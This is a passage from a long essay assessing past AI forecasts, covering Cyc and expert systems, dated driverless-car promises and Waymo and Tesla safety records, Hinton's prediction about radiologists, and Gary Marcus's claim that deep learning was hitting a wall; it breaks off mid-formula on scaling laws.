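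Cyc did have customers. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the Central Intelligence Agency, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among organisations that sought help from Cyc. The clinic's project was meant to let doctors search for patients who might suit a clinical study by typing a request in ordinary English. But Lenat's team first had to add new medical knowledge to Cyc, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Every expert system required this labour, and Cyc's general knowledge was supposed to reduce it.

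Marcus argues in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Lenat was right to pursue common sense, because AI systems need it and still lacked it when Marcus wrote. The goal was sensible, but Lenat was wrong to think that machines needed hand-written facts to reach it, as language models later showed. Lenat recalled that in the early 1980s his group was "pessimistic" about machine learning while others were enthusiastic. That pessimism partly explains why his forecast for Cyc was too optimistic.

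### Warnings at the height of the boom

While the money was still coming in, several leading researchers warned that expectations were too high. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told *Fortune* in 1982 that he feared a fad would create "romantic expectations" and end in great disappointment, "as happened before". The same article described the first-step fallacy by name. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale told the magazine that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances would need new ideas.

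That year the field's main American conference held a panel on the problem, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Its chairman, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years. Japan's project would achieve nothing, every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think this outcome, or even a milder version, was very likely.

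Schank was more pessimistic. Big companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people, many of whom had only read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint company presidents, who would complain to senior Defense Department officials, and research funding would fall. He also admitted his own error. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do all those things in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now thought fifty years might not be enough.

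John McDermott disagreed. He thought customers who got something useful, though less than they had hoped, would adjust their expectations and keep paying. Then someone in the audience asked for examples of successful systems other than his own. He named several but said he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years.

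He was right about the list, as DEC's and DuPont's figures for 1988 show, but too confident about the customers. The market for expert systems shrank at the end of the decade, about when Drew McDermott had specified in his scenario. Some companies kept their systems and Japan finished its programme, so the full worst case did not happen. But something close to the milder version did, though McDermott had considered even that unlikely.

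### Narrow tools and larger promises

Muehlhauser argues that the hype of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial tools and did not repeat the earlier promises of human-level AI. His evidence is fairly strong, since the collection of dated forecasts described earlier contains only three published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

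Some of the tools also worked. Wright (1993) reports that a program for configuring products reduced errors and costs in the ordering process, and credits XCON as the earliest well-known program of this kind. Software Memories' *AI memories* reports that at a small conference in 1984, someone from United Airlines said an expert system for pricing flights was earning the company more than $100 million a year. The writer assumed at the time that the speaker had made a mistake, and although others in the room believed the figure, it deserves little weight.

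Other evidence suggests that working systems were uncommon. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a system that turned astronomers' requests into scheduling instructions, and calls it one of "a very few" rule-based systems ever to enter operation. That is hard to reconcile with DuPont's hundred systems a year later, unless many of those were small or the Hubble system's developers knew little about what companies were doing.

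As Muehlhauser argues, most expert-system developers did not promise human-level AI. His argument does not cover the Fifth Generation project or Cyc, whose goals included ordinary conversation and common sense. Narrower promises could also be overconfident. DuPont's estimated savings averaged about $100,000 a year per system, which could easily justify a small program maintained by one specialist, but not the expectation that every expert system would match XCON.

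## Driverless cars

XCON's hand-written rules worked because DEC could describe its own components exactly. Nobody could describe driving that exactly, and in 2004 two economists used driving as an example of work that computers would struggle to take over. Within a decade, companies were promising driverless cars by specific dates, nearly all of which they missed.

### The left turn across traffic

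In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people at tasks that programmers can reduce to rules. Bookkeeping is one such task, but a truck driver has to interpret a constant stream of sights and sounds. They wrote that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it is "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. Their claim was hedged and described the software of their day, so it was weaker than saying that computers would never drive.

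The evidence at the time supported the forecasters. In March 2004 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none got as far as eight miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race, over 132 miles, in October 2005. Five vehicles finished. The winner, a Volkswagen called Stanley that a Stanford team had modified, took just under seven hours.

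Stanley's engineers had its software learn what drivable ground looks like from examples instead of writing rules for it. Lasers measured whether the ground just ahead was flat, and the software used those patches to learn to recognize drivable ground farther away in camera images. Neither race tested the left turn, because the desert had no oncoming traffic. To qualify for DARPA's third contest, in 2007, cars had to turn across a stream of vehicles with human drivers, and several managed it. Levy and Murnane were right that the rules were too hard to write down, but they did not allow for software that could learn much of what it needed from examples.

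### Promises with dates

Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009. Other companies followed, and their executives began to give dates for the arrival of driverless cars.

| Speaker and date | Promise | Deadline | What existed then | At the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people could "count on one hand" the years until they rode in one | 2017 | About a dozen test cars with safety drivers | Selected Phoenix residents could ride, usually with a safety driver |
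| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, August 2013 | "Committing to be ready" to sell self-driving cars | 2020 | A prototype | Driver assistance only |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume" taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | A small test fleet | Test cars with safety drivers; Ford gave up in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Self-driving cars would provide the "majority" of Lyft rides | 2021 | A partnership with General Motors (GM) | Almost all rides had human drivers |
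| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York without "a single touch" | End of 2017 | Driver assistance | No such trip |
| Dan Ammann, GM, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in dense cities, in large numbers | 2019 | Test cars in San Francisco | GM postponed the launch |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis "next year for sure" | 2020 | Driver assistance | None |

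Some of these promises were firmer than others. Ammann's depended on progress continuing at the same rate. Musk expected regulators to approve robotaxis only in some places at first, but he expressed no doubt about the million cars. Zimmer also predicted that private car ownership would nearly disappear in major American cities by 2025. Keenable includes that prediction in its list of missed deadlines.

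The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions by executives, mostly from around 2017. Eighteen had deadlines that had passed by the end of 2025, and Brooks counts none of them as met (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). The executives also had a financial interest in what they predicted. Tesla, for example, was already selling self-driving software it had not finished.

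### Rare situations

Most driving is repetitive, so a car that can handle ordinary traffic may go for hours without a mistake. The remaining difficulty comes from situations that are each very rare but of many different kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. It will meet one of them about every 1,000 miles, yet after a million miles of testing, its developers will have seen fewer than a tenth of the kinds.

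Brooks met one of these situations outside his house in San Francisco in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out into a steep, narrow street. An empty car belonging to Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, came down the hill and began squeezing past. Brooks stood in its way and made it back off. A human driver would have seen at once that the truck was not going to move, but the car tried twice more before turning round. Brooks thinks a remote employee finally redirected it.

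A rare situation can also affect a whole fleet at once. Waymo's cars can treat a traffic light that has lost power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee first. This procedure had worked in small power cuts. On 20 December 2025 a large one hit San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

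### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles, or *r* = 0.0000000109 per mile. If a fleet has the same death rate, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

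(1 − *r*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse, the researchers needed a distance long enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If one person died during the test, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles.

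Paddock told GlobalSpec that, as of 2016, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have a 99% chance of covering that distance without a death. A fleet ten times as deadly would have an 87% chance, so a record without deaths would barely help researchers tell the two apart.

An executive who had watched a driverless car complete a demonstration had good evidence that the technology could work, but very little about how often it would fail. A car that crashes on average once every 1,000 miles will complete a 20-mile demonstration without crashing about 98% of the time. Companies can also choose the route. In 2016 Tesla released a video of a car apparently driving itself. The director of its Autopilot software later testified that the company had mapped the route in advance and that the video did not show what customers' cars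 could do.

The calculation implied that companies could not prove driverless cars safe by test driving before they launched, not that the cars were unsafe or far off. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that people might have to wait for proof until many of the cars were on the road, which is roughly what happened.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, which projected that they would probably reach a million by early 2026. That projection was too optimistic, since Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the figure at more than half a million in November.

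Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, have each compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers an earlier and shorter period than Waymo's figures.

| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
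| Crashes serious enough to report to police | Not in the main comparison | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not given |

The two injury figures are close, though IIHS also had to rely on the mileage that Waymo publishes. Waymo's overall figure depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had. But Waymo reports 65% fewer injury crashes even in Los Angeles, where the improvement was smallest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash.

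This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do, but the evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo's cars have now driven almost the distance in the RAND calculation, but at the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. That is too few for a firm comparison, and Waymo's main figures combine deaths with serious injuries.

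Neither comparison covers freeways, where Waymo has had more trouble. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because its cars were entering closed construction zones. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen cases. Waymo resumed the rides later in the year, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into a closure near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

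California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market but continued street rides. It said the Burlingame incident caused no injuries or collisions. By the end of the month, Waymo had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

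### Tesla in late 2026

Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in every car, and later began running some cars without an employee. On 3 September 2026, it put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service there. Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas that week, including 45 Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). On the day of the Cybercab's launch, the federal road-safety regulator opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

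Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that by December an outside tracker put Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet at more than 1,300 cars, mostly in Texas and Florida. The 10 million miles are Tesla's figure, and the company did not make clear whether they include miles with a supervisor in the car.

Too little information is available to judge how safe Tesla's robotaxi service is. In July Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with no "notable" incident, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash, so Tesla's record would not be remarkable even if "notable" covered every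 injury. The Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), but nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate without the mileage.

### Late forecasts, wrong forecasts and Brooks's scorecard

Brin and Ammann were wrong mainly about timing. Waymo opened to the public three years after Brin's deadline, and GM's subsidiary Cruise began public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, three years after Ammann's. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis in 2020 was much further off, since Tesla had only about 1,300 six years after the deadline. Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was wrong in substance, because people in big cities kept their cars after driverless taxis arrived. Levy and Murnane's doubt about the left turn was also wrong in substance, though it was reasonable in 2004.

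Sceptics made mistakes too. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and GM closed the service the following year. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" when authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. But Waymo kept operating, and its cars were soon giving many times more rides than before.

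Brooks is the easiest sceptic to check because he published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. Many of them give the earliest year in which something could happen.

| Prediction about driverless taxis | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A service with fixed stops and limited hours in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 |
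| Services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive | 2025 | Waymo passed 10 areas in 2026, with cars used only as taxis |
| A service that stops anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |

Brooks was right that driverless taxis would spread much more slowly than executives said. His forecast for 2032 looks like a clear miss, since Waymo's service arrived eight years early. He does not quite concede this and classes such cases as "hemming and hawing", because remote employees still help the cars and Waymo chooses some of the stopping points. The remote help is a real difference, but passengers can order a car with nobody at the wheel, and most people would have understood him to be ruling that out.

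Giving earliest dates rather than expected dates also makes his record look better. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it would still be correct if the event happened in 2060. Such predictions were still informative in 2018, when many executives were promising the same things within three years.

In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla's taxis without steering wheels were "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla put the first ones into service eight months later. Brooks had not said how many cars would count as a realistic deployment, so he could reply that a few dozen in Texas did not.

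## The prediction that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016, Ford and Lyft promised driverless taxis by 2021, and Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans, by the same year. Hinton, who had helped to develop backpropagation, was speaking at a conference in Toronto that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

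"People should stop training radiologists now," Geoffrey Hinton said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience. Then he hedged: "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he himself found the argument compelling.

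Hinton was extrapolating from progress in classifying photographs. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. His team won in 2012 with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4%, while a person who had practised the task got about 5% wrong. Scans are also images, so it was natural to expect similar progress in reading them.

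His statement contains three claims, which need separate tests:

1. Software would read scans better than radiologists.
2. It would do so by 2021, or perhaps 2026.
3. Hospitals would therefore need far fewer radiologists, so nobody should train more.

Gans points out that Hinton was an expert on what software could learn to recognize in images, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things outside his field.

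### Accuracy in tests and in other hospitals

Software began to beat radiologists at narrow tasks almost at once. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025). But most such models answer one question about one type of scan, such as whether a chest CT shows lung nodules. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work.

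Accuracy also fell, by up to 20 percentage points, when researchers tested models on scans from other hospitals. Scanners and record-keeping differ between hospitals, and developers tend to train models on clear images with undisputed diagnoses. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because the staples leave bright streaks on the image. Among the products approved in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital.

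Hinton could have checked the record of earlier software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998, after trials in which radiologists did better with it than without it. By 2010 radiologists were using it to read about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 43 clinics, the seven that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68%. Many of those using it seem to have assumed that a film was clean if the software gave no warning. This record was a good reason to doubt that success in trials would carry over to clinics, although the software was far cruder than deep learning and therefore a poor guide to how accurate the new models would become.

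The best evidence for Hinton's prediction came in September 2026, when Alibaba's research institute and a hospital in Hangzhou published *RADAR* in *Science*. They trained the model on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and doctors' reports on them. It locates each organ and matches it with the part of the report that describes it, which keeps a small abnormality from getting lost among healthy tissue. It looks for 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures.

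The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random scan with a condition than to a random scan without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports an average of 0.913 on 39,160 examinations in the team's internal test and about 0.895 at eight outside centres. The outside tests covered fewer findings, but the drop is small compared with those of earlier models.

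The model was also tested against 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans from 300 patients. It did better than 23 of them, and three senior radiologists did slightly better than it did. Doctors normally also know a patient's symptoms, history and laboratory results, as 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026) notes, so a test on images alone probably overstates how well the software compares with them.

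Yee reports in *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist* that Stanford's Merlin, a second general model for abdominal CT, performed consistently on more than 44,000 scans from outside sites. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* says Merlin matched or beat models built for single tasks, though its developers still want to improve its report writing.

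Ten years after Hinton spoke, software can therefore match most radiologists at reading one difficult kind of scan under test conditions. His five-year claim failed, but his ten-year hedge is harder to grade. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took it to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements. By that standard, the hedge failed too. If Hinton meant only that software would read some important kinds of scan as well as a typical specialist, it came roughly true.

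Evidence from ordinary practice is still limited. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers found registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study, for only 0.3% of the AI radiology tools cleared in the United States.

### More products and more radiologists

AI products for radiology did arrive. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 medical devices that use AI, including 1,094 for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. It authorised 331 AI devices of all kinds in 2025. Hinton seems to have been unaware of how many there were, since in June 2026 he put the number of approved systems for interpreting scans at around a hundred.

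The number of American radiologists also grew. The workforce figures below come from a Yale study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, and the training figures come from AuntMinnie (2026).

| United States | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) |
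| Diagnostic radiology training places offered | 1,208 (2025) | 1,239 (2026) |
| Training places filled | 1,189 (2025) | 1,214 (2026) |

Most of the growth in the workforce only kept pace with the population, but employers want more radiologists than they can find. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 open job advertisements in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been up for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's slightly older figure of $520,000 was 48% higher than in 2015, while consumer prices rose by about a third. The only contrary sign is that fewer people applied for training in 2026, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026), but programmes still filled 98% of their diagnostic places.

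Britain also has a shortage of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the country has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, up from 29% a year earlier. The college campaigns for more posts, so it may overestimate the need. Despite the shortage, 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025 for lack of money. But demand for complex scans grew by 9% in a year, while the workforce grew by 4.3%.

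### Why automating a task did not replace the job

Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that the radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. Hinton did not know this, and explained in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026) that he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a job in which he only read scans.

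Many radiologists now work remotely and rarely meet a patient, so 36% may be too low an estimate of the share of the profession's work spent reading images. The figure also doesn't show that jobs are safe. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, a hospital would need 36% fewer radiologists.

People who looked at the whole job made better forecasts. According to *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), the Mayo Clinic's radiology department studied the threat in 2016, decided to use AI to improve its own work, and has since grown by 55% to more than 400 radiologists. In *Prediction Machines*, Gans and two fellow economists examined Hinton's claim and listed five roles that people would keep, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the software. They left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

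A radiologist can also help read scans even when the software is better at it. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz gives an example in Knowable Magazine in which software finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%. The radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the software misses. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together would miss only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The real gain would be smaller, because some nodules are hard for both to find and because, as with mammograms, people tend to defer to the software.

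Insurance rules also favor keeping a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers in the United States, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has checked, because one faulty program could harm many patients. One company calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". One exception is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a doctor. It must reject blurred pictures, and its maker covers the clinic against the software's errors.

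These rules would protect radiologists' jobs for a while no matter how good the software became, so full employment is weak evidence that the software reads scans badly. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said they "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment". AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and disagrees, arguing that AI can't yet do this on any meaningful scale.

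Finally, faster reading can raise demand. Suppose AI saves 30% of a radiologist's time per scan, and doctors respond to quicker, cheaper scans by ordering 40% more of them. The total work is then

0.7 × 1.4 = 0.98

of what it was, and a hospital with 100 radiologists needs 98. A 30% saving is realistic for reading alone, since the radiologists in the *RADAR* study read 30.7% faster with its help. But if reading is 36% of the job and the other duties grow in step with the number of scans, the hospital needs (0.36 × 0.7 + 0.64) × 1.4 ≈ 1.25 times as many radiologists as before.

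Something similar happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

Hinton now lists rising demand first among the reasons he was wrong. Demand created by AI's time savings may matter a great deal later, but it explains little of the record in Britain, where AI has hardly saved any time yet. Three-quarters of British departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload. Scans there are increasing because the population is ageing and medical guidelines recommend more of them. Extra demand also has a limit. If AI cut the time radiologists spend per scan by 90%, hospitals would have to do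 ten times as many scans to keep every radiologist busy, and they would need more technologists to perform them. The San Francisco Bay Area is already about 600 imaging technologists short of the number expected for its size, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026).

### Right direction, wrong date

In 2025 Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A year later he said he had been "way early", but he still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists perhaps consulted on a few tricky ones.

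This is a fairly strong defence of the claim about reading. In nine years, software went from detecting one disease on chest X-rays to detecting 146 findings in the abdomen, and it now performs much better in unfamiliar hospitals. It will probably keep improving faster than radiologists, and governments and insurers can change their rules.

The defence doesn't justify Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which made sense only if reading scans was most of the job. Specialist training takes at least five years, so anyone who started in 2017 qualified in about 2022. If American programmes had followed his advice, the country would now be missing five classes of about a thousand people each, or more than a tenth of its radiologists. His caveat that AI might need ten years would not have prevented this shortage, because he said to stop training people "now".

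"Right but early" also needs a deadline, or no evidence could count against it. Hinton has more or less supplied one. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports him saying that he was off by about a factor of three, which turns five years into fifteen and gives a date of 2031. By then, trials should show that software working alone does at least as well as doctors who have the patients' records, on ordinary patients at hospitals that had no part in building it. Insurers should be paying for readings that no doctor has checked, and a large share of all scans should be read this way. His claim about the job itself would also require the number of radiologists or their pay to fall while the number of scans kept rising.

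## The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus. He opened with Hinton's advice about radiologists and pointed out that deep learning had not yet replaced any of them. The essay became the best-known forecast that deep learning was nearing its limits. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. People still argue over whether Marcus was wrong, mainly because they disagree about what he predicted.

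### What Marcus wrote in 2022

Marcus described deep learning as a way of recognising patterns. He thought it suited jobs like tagging photos, where mistakes do little harm, but not jobs where one error can kill, because networks often fail on cases unlike their training examples. GPT-3, the leading language model at the time, was also bad at everyday reasoning. Marcus and Ernest Davis had given it a story in which someone absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead."

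Marcus mainly criticized scaling, the strategy of improving models by using more data, more computing power and larger networks. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that language models got steadily better at predicting words as all three increased. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, and that these "scaling laws" were only observations that "might not hold forever". He went further, writing that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He cited recent work at DeepMind and Google in which larger models were more fluent but hardly more truthful or better at reasoning.

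Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with the exact rules of symbolic AI. A program given the rule *x* = *y* + 2 can compute *x* for any *y*, including values it has not processed before. He argued that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form and that symbolic programs reasoned more reliably. Networks, he said, still struggled with arithmetic, and nobody could see why they reached their answers. His best evidence was a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one. He cited AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with tree search, as a successful hybrid.

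The essay gave no deadline, probability or measure of comprehension. Marcus hedged most of his claims in the text with "may" and "perhaps", but he didn't hedge the title. He also wrote that, in hindsight, Minsky and Papert had been "unduly pessimistic" about networks with several layers.

### Three claims that were easier to test

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had made a more specific claim in a 2020 paper. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages two people send each other, without ever seeing what they write about. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that they thought the octopus might pass for a person at first, but that harder questions, such as how to fight off a bear with sticks, would expose its shallow understanding.

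Bender and Koller tried such prompts on GPT-2, a model from 2019. It could not complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. This was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had published results showing that GPT-3, given a few worked examples in the prompt, got every two-digit addition in the test right. Later models also give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller could still maintain that a model trained on text alone understands nothing, but they can no longer use these failures as evidence.

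In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explains this. Fourteen months later, GPT-4 answered such questions easily. GPT-4 could also take images as input, but models trained only on text have since answered them too.

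LeCun made much the same mistake as Bar-Hillel had with the toy box. People rarely write that objects on a table move with it, but they often write about trays, removal vans and spilled drinks, and a model can learn this fact from those passages. LeCun's broader view, that text alone holds too little information about the world to produce human-level intelligence, does not depend on the table example and is still neither confirmed nor refuted.

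The third claim led to a bet. In June 2022, image generators could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, they tended to put it on the astronaut. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few months of research would fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI, and they bet $100. According to *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025), they chose five prompts, such as a llama with a bell on its tail, and allowed ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model produced at least one image that was correct in every detail for three of the five prompts.

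| Date | Model | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Professional graders |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Professional graders |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Gwern, the agreed referee |

Vitor lost, but Alexander had been overconfident too. What he expected to take a "few months" took about two and a half years. He had also declared victory in September 2022, based on images that the graders then rejected.

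Marcus accepted the result but not Alexander's suggestion that AI had mastered such prompts. He pointed out in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that the five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. He asked the same model for a new scene that included a three-headed bear and a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times out of four. Alexander had also found a more complicated prompt on which it failed. Marcus's favourite test was a horse riding an astronaut, and he reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 got this wrong in all four attempts in June 2025. The following April, Willison (2026) posted a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The model can evidently draw the scene, though a single picture that somebody chose to share doesn't show how often it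 succeeds.

### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger training runs were giving smaller gains than the companies had hoped. OpenAI's next big model had apparently improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said publicly that scaling laws were not physical laws. Marcus noted in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that he had written almost the same words in 2022. He recalled in Fortune (2025) that the field had been "absolutely furious" with him for saying it.

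Diminishing returns were part of the scaling laws from the start, however. In Kaplan's results, if data and network size grow to match, a model's error at predicting text follows roughly

error ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

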